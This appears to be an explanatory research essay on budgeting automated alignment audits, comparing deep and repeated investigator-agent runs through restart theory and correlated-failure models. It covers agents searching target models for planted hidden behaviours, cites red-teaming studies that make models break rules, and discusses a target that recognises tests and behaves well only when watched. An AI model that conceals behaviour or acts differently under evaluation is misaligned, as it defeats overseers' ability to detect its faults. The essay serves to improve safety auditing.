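Lorenz also shows that restarts always help if the median running time is less than half the average. Restarting at the median gives each attempt an even chance of finishing, so the expected total time is at most twice the median. This test doesn't depend on the program's speed. If every run takes twice as long, restarts remain just as useful and the best cutoff doubles. In an audit, this holds only if the fixed overhead doubles too.

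Not every skewed distribution makes restarting worthwhile. Lorenz proves that restarting after some cutoff always helps when running times are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. But the gain is marginal until the standard deviation of the natural logarithm exceeds about 0.8. At that value, roughly one run in six takes more than 2.2 times as long as the median. An auditor whose runs vary less than this gains little from restarts.

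### Runs that cannot recognize success

A Las Vegas algorithm stops when it has solved the problem, but an investigator agent has no such stopping signal. It may find the behavior without recognizing it, or be confident about a false lead, so it uses its full allowance whether or not it has succeeded. The auditor therefore wants to maximize the chance of detection within the budget, rather than minimize the expected computation needed to succeed, as a programmer would when success is recognizable.

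The two aims can call for different runs. If each attempt uses c tokens and succeeds with probability p, repeating it until it succeeds takes c/p tokens on average, which some researchers call the cost of pass. When p is small, -ln(1 - p) is close to p, so ranking runs by cost of pass gives almost the same order as ranking them by r. When p is large, the orders can differ. Suppose a shallow run uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, while a deep run uses 300,000 and succeeds 90% of the time. Their costs of pass are 200,000 and 333,000 tokens, so a searcher who can stop at the first success uses fewer tokens on average by repeating the shallow run. But an auditor with 300,000 tokens has a 90% chance of success with one deep run and 87.5% with three shallow ones. The shallow runs produce more successes on average, 1.5 against 0.9, but often two or three of them find the same behavior,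 and the repeats don't help the auditor.

Studies of deadlines are therefore a better guide to audits than studies of average running time. Lorenz (2016) observes in *Completion Probabilities and Parallel Restart Strategies under an Imposed Deadline* that once an algorithm has a time limit, the probability of finishing within it becomes the measure of quality. Van Moorsel and Wolter (2004), in *Meeting Deadlines through Restart*, studied the problem for computer networks, where a user must decide when to give up on a slow download and click "reload". Unlike an audit run, a successful download stops early, but this doesn't change the chance of missing the deadline. That happens only if every attempt fails, and failed attempts run to their full length.

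Wolter's later chapter, also titled *Meeting Deadlines through Restart*, derives the same rule as Dong and Shigida, which is to choose the restart time that maximizes -ln(1 - p)/t. This rule is an approximation that does not depend on the deadline and becomes exact as the deadline grows. Similarly, doubling a large audit budget should roughly double the number of runs without changing their length.

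The chapter also gives a log-normal example fitted to internet data, with a deadline of about four times the average completion time. Without restarts, 97.8% of tasks meet the deadline. Splitting the time into four equal attempts raises this to 99.4%, while a single restart made almost immediately lowers it to 97.7%. In this example, it hardly matters whether the restart time is chosen to meet long deadlines or to minimize the average completion time. The best restart time for long deadlines is about 14% shorter than the best one for the average, but using it raises the average by only 0.2%.

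Wolter concludes that restarting too late does much less harm than restarting too soon. The same is true in the audit example, where runs four times as long as the medium ones still find the behavior 76% of the time, but runs 40% as long as the medium ones find it only 55% of the time. An auditor who is unsure of the right depth should therefore choose longer runs, unless they have reason to think the hazard falls from the beginning.

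Restarts also help only with transient failures. If an agent has no chance of finding a behavior with the tools it has, fresh runs will fail just as the first did.

### What shapes the hazard in an audit

An agent that settles on a wrong idea early and never drops it will produce a falling hazard, meaning that the longer a run goes without finding the behavior, the less likely it is to find it at the next step. Anthropic reports that its investigator agent struggles with "fixating on early hypotheses", and introduced an outer loop over many parallel agents to address this. Agents on AuditBench also chase false leads. In one setting, they could read summaries of conversations between the target and Petri, an automated auditing tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with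 summaries used their questions to test ideas from them, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised.

To see how much fixation could matter, suppose that 30% of runs start on a productive lead and the rest never find one. A productive run has a constant hazard and takes 25,000 tokens on average to succeed, and every run has a fixed overhead of 10,000 tokens. The overall hazard falls as runs get longer, even though no individual run gets worse, because more of the runs still searching are those without a productive lead. A single run with the whole 400,000 tokens succeeds just under 30% of the time. The best depth is about 22,500 tokens, excluding overhead, and 12 such runs succeed about 90% of the time because each restart gives the agent another chance at a productive lead.

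Experiments on other tasks suggest that such fixation is common. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), language-model agents had to work out how variables were related in simple equations. They tended to commit early to a hypothesis and read new evidence as support for it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave some agents a wrong hypothesis before they searched a set of documents. Depending on the model, this led the agents to retrieve less of the counter-evidence, open less of it, or keep the error even after opening it. Because these agents didn't form the hypothesis themselves, the experiment can't show how often an agent would fixate on its own idea.

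Other evidence suggests that long runs don't always get stuck. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments one at a time and saw the measured results of each. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, and the analysis ruled out entrenchment in their prior beliefs. If anything, the models overreacted to new data. Numerical feedback may make a bad idea easier to abandon. A target model's replies are more ambiguous, and the target may have learned to conceal the behavior, so an audit is probably more like the document search.

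Restarting also doesn't help with fixation if the new agent adopts the same wrong idea. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) measures early commitment by running an agent repeatedly on the same input and checking how similar its internal states are across runs at a given step. High similarity on a wrong interpretation would suggest that restarting is unlikely to help an auditor.

The hazard may rise at first, while the agent is still learning its tools. The agent may also need to make several discoveries in sequence, and each restart discards any clue it has found. Suppose it must find a clue and then work out what the clue means, and that each step has a constant hazard and takes 100,000 tokens on average. With 400,000 tokens and no fixed overhead per run, one long run succeeds 91% of the time. The chance that at least one run succeeds falls to 71% with four runs of 100,000 tokens and 35%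 with 16 runs of 25,000.

Some behaviors also take a long conversation to appear. One AuditBench model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on, and another grows more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. An agent that asks each model one question is unlikely to notice either change. Petri runs conversations of many turns. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 41 of 64 runs, agents with Petri's summaries identified a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 of 64 for agents that could only chat with the target.

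This comparison doesn't show that deeper runs would have succeeded. The Petri conversations took place before the run and didn't count toward its 25,000 tokens, and a run of that size can hold a few long conversations or many short ones. A longer conversation can also bring out a behavior that the agent fails to recognize. The summaries for the peppy model directly described its escalating enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy. An auditor who suspects a slow-building behavior could therefore ask for longer conversations before trying deeper runs.

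Late in a run, the hazard may fall because the agent loses track of its work. Anthropic found that its agents sometimes struggled to maintain state over a long investigation in ways that a human would not. An agent that forgets which ideas it has rejected may test them again. It could also discover the behavior and then leave it out of its final report. In that case p(d) would decrease with depth, and the hazard would no longer describe the run, because it assumes that a success is permanent. The auditor can still compare values of -ln(1 - p)/c, as long as p is the chance that the final report names the behavior.

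If the hazard of a typical audit rises while the agent learns and falls once it is stuck or confused, the success curve is S-shaped and the best run length is finite. To estimate that length, an auditor could make a set of deep runs on a planted behavior and have a judge who knows the answer mark when each agent first identified it. These runs would give an estimate of the whole curve, but it may not match the results of actual short runs, because an agent that knows it has only 25,000 tokens may work differently from one that expects 100,000.

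Wolter found that a few hundred completion times were usually enough to estimate a good restart time for internet connections, where nearly every attempt succeeds. At a 13% success rate, an auditor would need about 770 runs to see 100 successes. Pooling runs from many targets would be quicker but misleading. Even if every target has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard falls because runs on easy targets tend to succeed first. The auditor would mistake this fall for evidence that short runs are better, even though restarting a run only gives the agent a new line of attack on the same target.

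## What do experiments with AI agents show about depth and repetition?

According to the hazard argument, restarting helps when a run's chance of success falls as it goes on, and hurts when the run needs to build on its earlier work. Researchers have compared many short runs with fewer, longer ones under a fixed budget on programming, engineering and robotics tasks. Repetition worked better in some experiments and depth in others, depending mostly on how much useful work a restart discards and how long an agent needs to get its first result.

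### Contest problems, where a restart loses little

Dong and Shigida gave several models 216 problems from Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and judges solutions automatically. The budget for each problem was $2 or, in a separate comparison, 50 model calls. They compared three ways to spend it. In the first, the model made independent attempts, writing a complete solution in one call without seeing earlier ones. In the second, a single agent could run code in a terminal, submit drafts to the judge and revise them. In the third, three such agents worked separately, each with a third of the money. A problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any submission.

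Independent attempts solved more problems than either agent setup at every budget, for every model and at all three levels of difficulty. They also solved more problems when the researchers measured the budget in calls instead of dollars, so the agents' higher cost per call doesn't explain the result.

This is weaker evidence for short runs than it seems. Dong and Shigida also varied the agent's spending limit on an easy problem, which Claude Sonnet 4 solved in just under 30% of single calls. As the limit rose, the logarithm of the agent's failure probability fell almost linearly. The agent's hazard per dollar was therefore nearly constant, and changing the length of its runs would have made little difference. Single calls did better because their hazard per dollar was higher. The experiment mainly compares single calls with agent runs, and an investigator agent can't work in a single call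 because it has to question the target model to learn anything.

Fixation does not seem to have been the agents' main problem either. When a model classified the weaknesses in the failed agent runs, the most common was an algorithm that was too slow, at 19.3%. Cycling through similar wrong strategies accounted for 7.4%.

Other experiments also suggest that agents get stuck. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had a limited number of queries to find a hidden solution, such as the highest point of an unseen curve. They often committed early to a trap and made poor use of additional queries. The paper proposes splitting the queries among independent threads as one remedy. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token limits on cybersecurity tasks and found that raising the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly helped one of its two models.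 But low returns late in a run don't prove that a restart would do better, since the unsolved tasks may have been too hard for that model.

### Tasks where progress accumulates

In engineering design, a restart discards useful progress. Chi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier-Eng*, had a model improve working designs, such as a charging schedule for a battery, while a simulator scored each version. On ten tasks, they spent a total of 256 steps on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 independent chains of revisions and kept the best design. The average score, as a fraction of the best score on each task, fell from 1.00 with one chain to 0.99 with 2 and 4 chains, 0.97 with 8 and 0.91 with 16.

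In a longer test on 47 tasks, the rate of improvement fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps already taken. Restarts should help less here than they usually do under a falling hazard, because each new chain starts from the original design and its quick early gains largely repeat those of the other chains. At the measured rate, a chain of 16 steps makes a little over half as many improvements as a chain of 256, so the best of 16 short chains has to make up for many missing refinements to match the long one.

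Using several shorter chains instead of one long one lowers the score only slightly, unless the chains are very short. Eight chains of 32 steps scored only 3% below the single long chain, probably because most improvements came in roughly the first 30 steps. The experiment used only one model, and the scores include what the starting design already achieved.

Feedback from failed attempts can be just as valuable. In *SPROUT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write software, and saved the state of the agent's computer after every step. When an attempt fails, the model reads the test results, chooses a step to return to and writes a new first move from there. The researchers call each continuation a branch.

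GPT-5.6 Luna solved 52 of 113 tasks (46.0%) on its first attempt. One branch for each failed task raised the share to 68.1%. Planning four branches at once raised it to 75.2%, but planning 32 raised it only to 77.9%, while total token use grew from 0.57 to 1.85 billion. Spreading the branches over several rounds worked much better, because later branches could draw on the failures of earlier ones. The table shows four ways to use up to eight branches per task.

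| Rounds | Branches per round | Tasks solved | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 76.1% | 745 |
| 2 | 4 | 85.8% | 674 |
| 4 | 2 | 89.4% | 567 |
| 8 | 1 | 91.2% | 526 |

Even two branches run in sequence recovered 39 of the 61 failed tasks, compared with 36 for 32 branches run simultaneously. All the branches in one round rely on the same diagnosis of the failure, so a wrong diagnosis can probably make them all fail. The token counts somewhat exaggerate the advantage of multiple rounds, because the count for each single-round plan includes all the tokens used to plan 32 branches.

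Unlike a fresh run, each of these branches inherits part of a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues tested fresh runs separately, and four per task solved 68.1% of the tasks with 1,409 million tokens. Branching in two rounds solved 85.8% with 652 million. Starting from nothing is wasteful when a failed attempt contains work worth keeping and a reliable account of what went wrong.

Questioning may benefit in a similar way. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), models asked for missing information in logic puzzles and problems about gene regulation. For the same total number of questions, they often did better when they spread the questions over more turns than when they asked more per turn. An investigator agent can likewise use one reply from the target model to choose its next question.

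But sequential work is not always better. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 harnesses, which are programs that select the earlier solution a model should try to improve next. They used three mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square, and four models, for 12 combinations. For the smallest models, the baseline harness made 1,600 attempts in 100 rounds of 16 candidates. Other versions produced fewer candidates per round and ran for more rounds.

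Shifting the budget toward more rounds helped some combinations of model and problem and hurt others. After correction for multiple comparisons, no harness was significantly better than the baseline across all 12 combinations. Gupta and colleagues cite another study in which fewer, deeper generations did better at circle packing under a fixed token budget, but their own tests showed no consistent advantage for either approach. Chi and colleagues compared depth and width using one model and one harness, so their result may not hold for others.

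### How long the first success takes

Another experiment comes closer to explaining when splitting the budget helps. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents write control programs for simulated robots, test them and revise them. They compared one long session with three fresh attempts, each a third as long, from which they kept the one with the best validation score. The table gives the programs' average success rates on new starting positions in RoboLab, their hardest set of tasks.

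| Model | Median time to first success | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 minutes | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 minutes | 21.1% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 minutes | 57.1% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 59 minutes | 14.8% | 23.1% |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 minutes | 6.4% | 30.1% |

Splitting the budget into shorter sessions helped the two models that typically succeeded within 40 minutes and hurt the three that needed longer. The gains were smaller than the typical variation between repeated sessions, but the losses were larger. Stopping too soon hurt results much more than stopping too late, as it does with restarts in computer networks.

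The most extreme case involved tasks in which the agent had to work around a hardware fault, such as a miscalibrated arm, that it hadn't been told about. Opus 5 typically had its first success after 28 minutes. Its programs succeeded 96.7% of the time after one hour-long session, but only 30.6% of the time after the best of three 20-minute attempts. Of these experiments, this is perhaps the most like an audit, because the agent has to deal with something nobody has described to it.

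Wang and colleagues recommend measuring the time to first success in a pilot, making sessions at least that long, and using any further budget for more sessions in parallel. This is a useful rule of thumb, but the median time to first success isn't enough to justify it. If the hazard were constant and sessions had no start-up overhead, splitting a long session into shorter ones would make no difference, however long the median. The large losses from splitting suggest that these agents had little chance of success early in a session and that their hazard rose later.

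Part of the loss came from attempts that produced nothing to grade. Kimi-k3 submitted a program in 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. An auditor can avoid some of this waste by requiring a report before the budget runs out, as AuditBench does at 25,000 tokens.

The rule has exceptions. GPT-5.6-sol typically succeeded within 11 minutes on the tasks with hidden faults, yet it did 5 points better with one long session than with three 20-minute attempts. A first success may be a program that works only occasionally, and further work can make it more reliable. The median time to success also leaves out runs that never succeeded. In an audit where 87% of runs fail, a median based on the other 13% is weak evidence of how long to persist.

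### What changes when there is no score or checker

Runs that are slightly too short can do more harm in an audit than in a design task like those in Frontier-Eng. A Frontier-Eng chain that stops early still has a usable design, so splitting the budget moderately across chains does little harm. But an auditing agent that has only narrowed the behavior down to "something political" may get no credit, and an auditor who combines several such reports may still not know what the behavior is.

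On the other hand, detection needs only one success, so several weak runs can add up to a good chance of finding the behavior. Three mediocre engineering designs don't combine this way, because the best of them may still be mediocre. So neither the small losses from splitting in Frontier-Eng nor the gains from depth can be converted into changes in detection probability.

Most of these experiments also have an automatic checker, which auditors usually lack. The checker makes repetition more useful by picking the successful attempt out of many failures.

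Checkers also help depth by showing the agent what to fix. When Liu and colleagues hid the test results and revealed only whether an attempt had passed, branching solved 53.1% of tasks, down from 85.8%. Four fresh attempts solved 68.1%, but used about twice as many tokens. With equal token use, most of the advantage of building on failed work might have disappeared.

An agent that checks its own work can do worse than one that doesn't. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent without a judge built its own test for whether the robot had placed an object correctly. The test returned a success result 699 times, and 91% of those results were wrong. Because the agent stopped trying whenever the test indicated success, its programs succeeded only 4.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two otherwise identical runs. An investigator agent that accepts a false lead as confirmed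 could waste the rest of a long run in the same way.

Without a checker, the reports from many audit runs are harder to sort, but a long run also lacks the feedback that made depth so effective in software. It is therefore unclear whether this favors depth or repetition in an audit.

### What audits and red-teaming studies have varied

No published study of auditing or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) appears to vary the length of a run while keeping the total budget fixed. Most studies set one limit on run length and vary something else. AuditBench varies the agent's tools. Of two studies that use Petri, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) allows the auditor 30 turns and tests ways to make the scenarios more realistic, while *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) allows 60 and varies the auditor's resources.

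*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closest, with Petri conversations of up to 2, 10 or 30 turns. The researchers tested whether removing training examples they expected to cause misbehavior would make the resulting model safer. With a limit of 30 turns, the filtered model misbehaved less than the unfiltered one. With a limit of 10, filtering showed no benefit, as misbehavior scores rose over the original model's by 0.31 with filtering and 0.26 without it.

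The paper suggests that short conversations rarely create enough sustained pressure to bring out a trained tendency, but it does not test this explanation. The longer audits also used more turns in total, so the results don't show whether more short conversations would have worked better with the same number of turns. The 1,500 audits of each model at 30 turns covered only 15 types of failure, so they provide less evidence than 1,500 independent audits would.

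*PsychoPass* (2026), a red-teaming study, reports 7,525 attempts to make four models break their rules in conversations of up to eight turns. About 70% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. If the chance of success were the same on every turn, the successful attempts would have taken 3.7 turns on average, so the hazard seems to fall only slightly as a conversation continues. Even that slight fall may be due to pooling the four models, because their success rates ranged from 48% to 81%.

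Longer conversations can also reach failures that short ones miss. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found new failures in later turns, although several turns had a higher success rate than one only for some tasks and models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared attacks allowed up to 50 interactions with attacks limited to 10 and found that some methods depended heavily on the higher limit. Because the total budget grew too, the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of more effort.

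Two other studies do divide a fixed budget, but for different kinds of audit. *AgentProv* (2026) tests whether two online services are running the same model by sending each the same prompts many times. With five samples per prompt, increasing the number of prompts from 20 to 60 raised the detection rate only from 65.6% to 68.6%. Taking more samples per prompt helped more. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) studies how thoroughly to check AI-written programs for computer-aided design. More thorough checks could make the overall evaluation less reliable because they left money for fewer tasks and repeated attempts, and no level of checking was best in all cases. Neither study addresses how long an agent should investigate a hidden behavior.

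### The missing experiment

AuditBench already provides much of what researchers would need to compare depth with repetition. Its 16 runs of 25,000 tokens on each target total 400,000 tokens, which could instead be divided into 32 runs of 12,500, eight of 50,000 or four of 100,000. Researchers could run all four plans on the same 56 targets, with the same agent and tools, and tell each agent its limit in advance. They would then need to adjust the number of runs so that the plans cost the same in dollars, including tool output, the target's replies and checking.

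The number of guesses also has to be equal across plans. If every run ends with ten guesses, 32 short runs produce 320 and four long ones only 40, which gives repetition an unfair advantage when the judge knows the answer. A model without access to the answer could merge the reports from each plan into a single list of ten. Scoring both the original guesses and the merged list would show whether a plan failed to find the behavior or found it but lost it among false leads.

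This experiment would need more than one round. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) tested agents with limits of 25, 50 and 150 steps. In the first round, a higher limit seemed to help one model, but two further rounds showed that the difference was mostly random variation. At the standard setting, that model solved 21 of 30 problems in the first round and 27 in each of the others. Of its 71 failures across all settings, 59 came from runs that hit a limit, so researchers should also record which runs ended that way.

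The same caution applies to 56 targets. If two plans gave different results on 12 of them, one plan would have to do better on at least ten of those 12 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The true threshold is higher, because the targets share only 14 behaviors. Three rounds of all four plans would require the agents to write about 270 million tokens. Researchers should also report the results for each behavior separately. Depth may work better for a behavior that builds up over a long conversation, while repetition works better for another, and the average could hide both effects.

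A version with Petri could compare one conversation of 60 turns with several of 10 turns on the same scenario. Six short conversations would have the same total number of turns but cost less, because there is more text to reread at each turn as a conversation grows. If rereading accounted for nearly all the cost and earlier text were billed at the full rate, one 60-turn conversation would cost as much as 36 conversations of 10 turns.

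## Why do runs miss the same behavior, and how is that modeled?

Even if every run starts afresh, the runs may not fail independently. Some behaviors are hard for every run to find, and sometimes all the runs rely on the same faulty prompt, data or grader. These two causes of shared failure need different remedies.

### Independent on one target, correlated across many

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that made ten attempts at each of two programming problems. It solved one problem nine times and the other once. Suppose its true chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1. If we know which problem the agent is working on, a failed attempt doesn't change the chance that the next one will fail, so the attempts are conditionally independent.

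Now suppose somebody picks one of the two problems at random and doesn't tell us which. The first attempt fails half the time. When it does, the agent is probably working on the hard problem, so the second attempt fails with probability 0.82. The two attempts' failures are correlated when the problem is picked at random, although neither attempt influenced the other.

An auditor of a new model doesn't know how likely each run is to find a given hidden behavior. If ten runs miss the behavior, it is probably harder to find than average, so the eleventh run has a lower chance of finding it than the first did. When a planted behavior has a known 13% chance of being found in each run, ten misses are bad luck, and the eleventh run still has a 13% chance.

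The auditor therefore has to average over the behaviors that the target might have. If E stands for that average, then

P(at least one success) = 1 - E[(1 - p)^n]

Putting the average p into the usual formula overstates this chance whenever p varies and there is more than one run. In the programming example, it gives a 75% chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, but the true figure is 59%.

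### What makes runs on one target fail together

Runs can also fail together when the target and the behavior are fixed, if they share something that can go wrong.

One such common cause is the seed prompt, the instruction that starts each run. Suppose half the prompts an auditor might write give a run a 26% chance of finding the behavior, while the other half steer it away from the right topic and give it no chance. The average chance is 13%. If ten runs share one prompt drawn at random from this pool, the chance that at least one run finds the behavior is 48%, compared with 75% if each run gets its own randomly drawn prompt.

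Runs can also miss the same behavior because they share cached evidence. To save money, an auditor may have every run read the same stored conversations instead of questioning the target again. If the behavior never appeared in those conversations, no run will find it there. Evidence can also mislead many runs in the same way, as the conversation summaries did in AuditBench.

A shared grader can cause the audit to miss a behavior that a run has found. If the model that screens the reports classifies a slight political slant as harmless, it will reject every correct report of one, so adding runs will not help.

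Anthropic's auditing game may show such an effect. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate from 13% to only 42%. Four independent runs would do as well if somebody always recognized a correct report. Variation in difficulty can't explain the shortfall, because all the agents faced the same target. Either the agents tended to fail together or the pooling process lost correct findings.

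A target model that recognizes tests causes a different problem. Suppose it detects the test in 90% of runs and behaves well whenever it does. If p would otherwise be 13%, it falls to 1.3% in every run. The runs can still be independent, but ten of them now have only a 12% chance of success, and the auditor needs 106 to reach 75%. If the model instead recognizes something that all the runs share, such as the name of a fictitious company, it may behave well in all of them or in none. With a 90% chance that it recognizes the name, ten runs have less than an 8% chance of success, and more runs can't raise that above 10%.

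Researchers can estimate how often a model recognizes tests by counting how often it says it might be in one. That rate doesn't directly show how much lower p is, because a model may suspect a test and misbehave anyway, or recognize one without mentioning it.

### The difficulty function

Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming. Separate teams write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. That answer should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

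Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed what that assumption requires. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. This is now usually called the difficulty function. If we draw two programmers and one input at random, both versions fail with probability

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If versions failed independently, the formula would have only the first term, E[θ]². The variance adds to this unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee prove that versions, however many there are, fail independently only in that case, which they consider unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate is therefore not evidence of independence.

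In an audit, behaviors correspond to inputs and runs to programmers, so θ, the chance that a run misses a given behavior, is 1 - p. Variation in p across behaviors makes two runs more likely to both miss than if their misses were independent, and the increase equals the variance of p.

The effect can be large even when the average failure rate is tiny. In a hypothetical example from Eckhardt and Lee, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no failures at all. A majority vote of five versions would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude if the versions failed independently, but it reduces the rate by only about two because some inputs are harder than others. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions instead of five.

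Voting can also increase errors, because a larger panel is more likely to return the wrong answer on inputs where more than half of the versions fail. Extra runs can't hurt an audit in this way if one correct report is enough, but they can if the auditor believes a suspicion only when most runs report it. At p = 13%, a single run reports the behavior 13% of the time, while a majority of three runs does so less than 5% of the time.

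### A test with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

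Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight versions failed.

Some students had made the same mistake. Four, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Programs with different mistakes could also fail together, because certain inputs were hard to handle correctly. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the program.

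*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the joint failures partly to ambiguities in the specification. That would make the specification a common cause, like a bad seed prompt. Knight and Leveson had rejected this explanation for their own experiment. They had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from it. The difficulty function therefore describes their result better.

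Repetition still helped, but far less than it would have if failures were independent. According to the reply, the average version failed on 0.07% of inputs and three versions voting by majority failed on 0.004%, an improvement of about 18 times. With independent failures, the improvement would have been more than 600 times. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. A later NASA study of 20 programs, written at four universities, found that it did not hold for another problem either.

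Runs of one investigator agent probably have more in common than these students did. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misunderstand things in the same way. All runs of an agent use the same model, so they have exactly the same training. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's theory to versions developed by different methods and finds that using different methods makes joint failure less likely.

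### From difficulty to correlation

If p has mean m over the possible behaviors, the correlation between the outcomes of two runs on the same randomly chosen behavior is

ρ = Var(p) / (m(1 - m))

It is 0 if all behaviors are equally hard to find, and 1 if runs always find some behaviors and never find the others. For the two programming problems, it is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

To predict the result of many runs, we need the whole difficulty distribution and not just its variance. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and can describe many patterns of values between 0 and 1. Its mean is a/(a + b). The number of successes in n runs then follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution, with correlation

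ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

All n runs miss with probability

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n - 1)/(a + b + n - 1)

Each factor is the probability that the next run misses the behavior, given that all earlier runs missed it. The factors increase because each miss makes it more likely that the behavior is hard to find.

With a mean of 13% and a correlation of 0.3, a + b = 1/0.3 - 1 = 2.33, so a is 0.303 and b is 2.03. The first run succeeds 13% of the time. If it misses, the second has a 9.1% chance, and if the first nine miss, the tenth has a 2.7% chance. Ten runs succeed 44% of the time, compared with 75% for independent runs, and the auditor would need about 160 runs to reach 75%. In this distribution, about a third of the behaviors have a p below 1%.

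The difficulty distribution may also include behaviors that a given kind of run can never find. Let u be this undetectable share, and suppose that all other behaviors have the same detection probability, p₁. Then

P(at least one success) = (1 - u)(1 - (1 - p₁)^n)

The mean is m = (1 - u)p₁, and the correlation is (p₁ - m)/(1 - m). A mean of 13% and a correlation of 0.3 require p₁ = 39% and u = 67%. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds is then only 33%, and further runs barely raise it.

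The table compares the two models for ten runs with an average p of 13%.

| Correlation | Chance of success, beta-binomial | Chance of success, undetectable share | Undetectable share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 55% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 18% | 82% |

An auditor who knows only the average and the correlation therefore can't tell how well ten runs will do. It is also hard to tell which model is closer to the truth. If a behavior has a p of 1%, ten runs will all miss it 90% of the time, so in a small experiment it looks much like a behavior that runs can never find.

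A simpler formula from survey research can give a lower chance of success than the beta-binomial model. It counts n correlated answers as n/(1 + (n - 1)r) independent ones, where r is the correlation. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.3 would count as 2.7 independent runs, which gives a 31% chance of success instead of the beta-binomial model's 44%.

The survey formula measures how precisely the average of n answers estimates the population's average. That precision depends only on how pairs of answers vary together. The chance of at least one success depends on how often all n runs miss, which can differ widely between distributions with the same pairwise correlation. The survey formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate this chance. For a thousand runs with a correlation of 0.1, it gives a 75% chance, while the beta-binomial model gives more than 99% and the model with an undetectable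 share gives 60%.

### Common causes and the two beacons

For common causes, reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which has nothing to do with the beta distribution. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and that the rest occur independently. If a run fails with probability Q = 1 - p, a common cause defeats every run with probability c = βQ. Let f be the chance that a run fails when there is no common cause, which is (Q - c)/(1 - c). Then

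P(at least one success) = (1 - c)(1 - f^n)

For p = 13% and β = 0.3, c is 0.26 and f is 0.82, so ten runs succeed 63% of the time.

This is the same formula as for an undetectable share, with c in place of u, so counting successes within one batch of runs can't distinguish a faulty prompt from an undetectable behavior. If a faulty prompt caused the batch to fail, the next batch could succeed with a new prompt. If the behavior is undetectable for this kind of run, the next batch will fail too, and the auditor needs better tools or a different kind of run.

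β should not be confused with the correlation. The two are nearly equal when failures are rare, as they are in good hardware. In an audit most runs fail anyway, and a β of 0.3 corresponds here to a correlation of only 0.05.

The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how much can depend on a common cause. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Each of its two flight recorders carried an underwater sound beacon, but two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. After further searches failed, the French investigators asked a team led by Lawrence Stone, the search theorist who had worked on the search for the *Scorpion*, where the wreck was likely to be.

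Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they dealt with the silence. They estimated that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing within 1,730 meters had a 0.9 chance of hearing a working one. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was

0.8² × (1 - 0.1²) + 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.92

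If the beacons were so close together that they always succeeded or failed together, the team put the chance at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. It gave this case a weight of 0.75 and independence a weight of 0.25, for an overall chance of 0.77.

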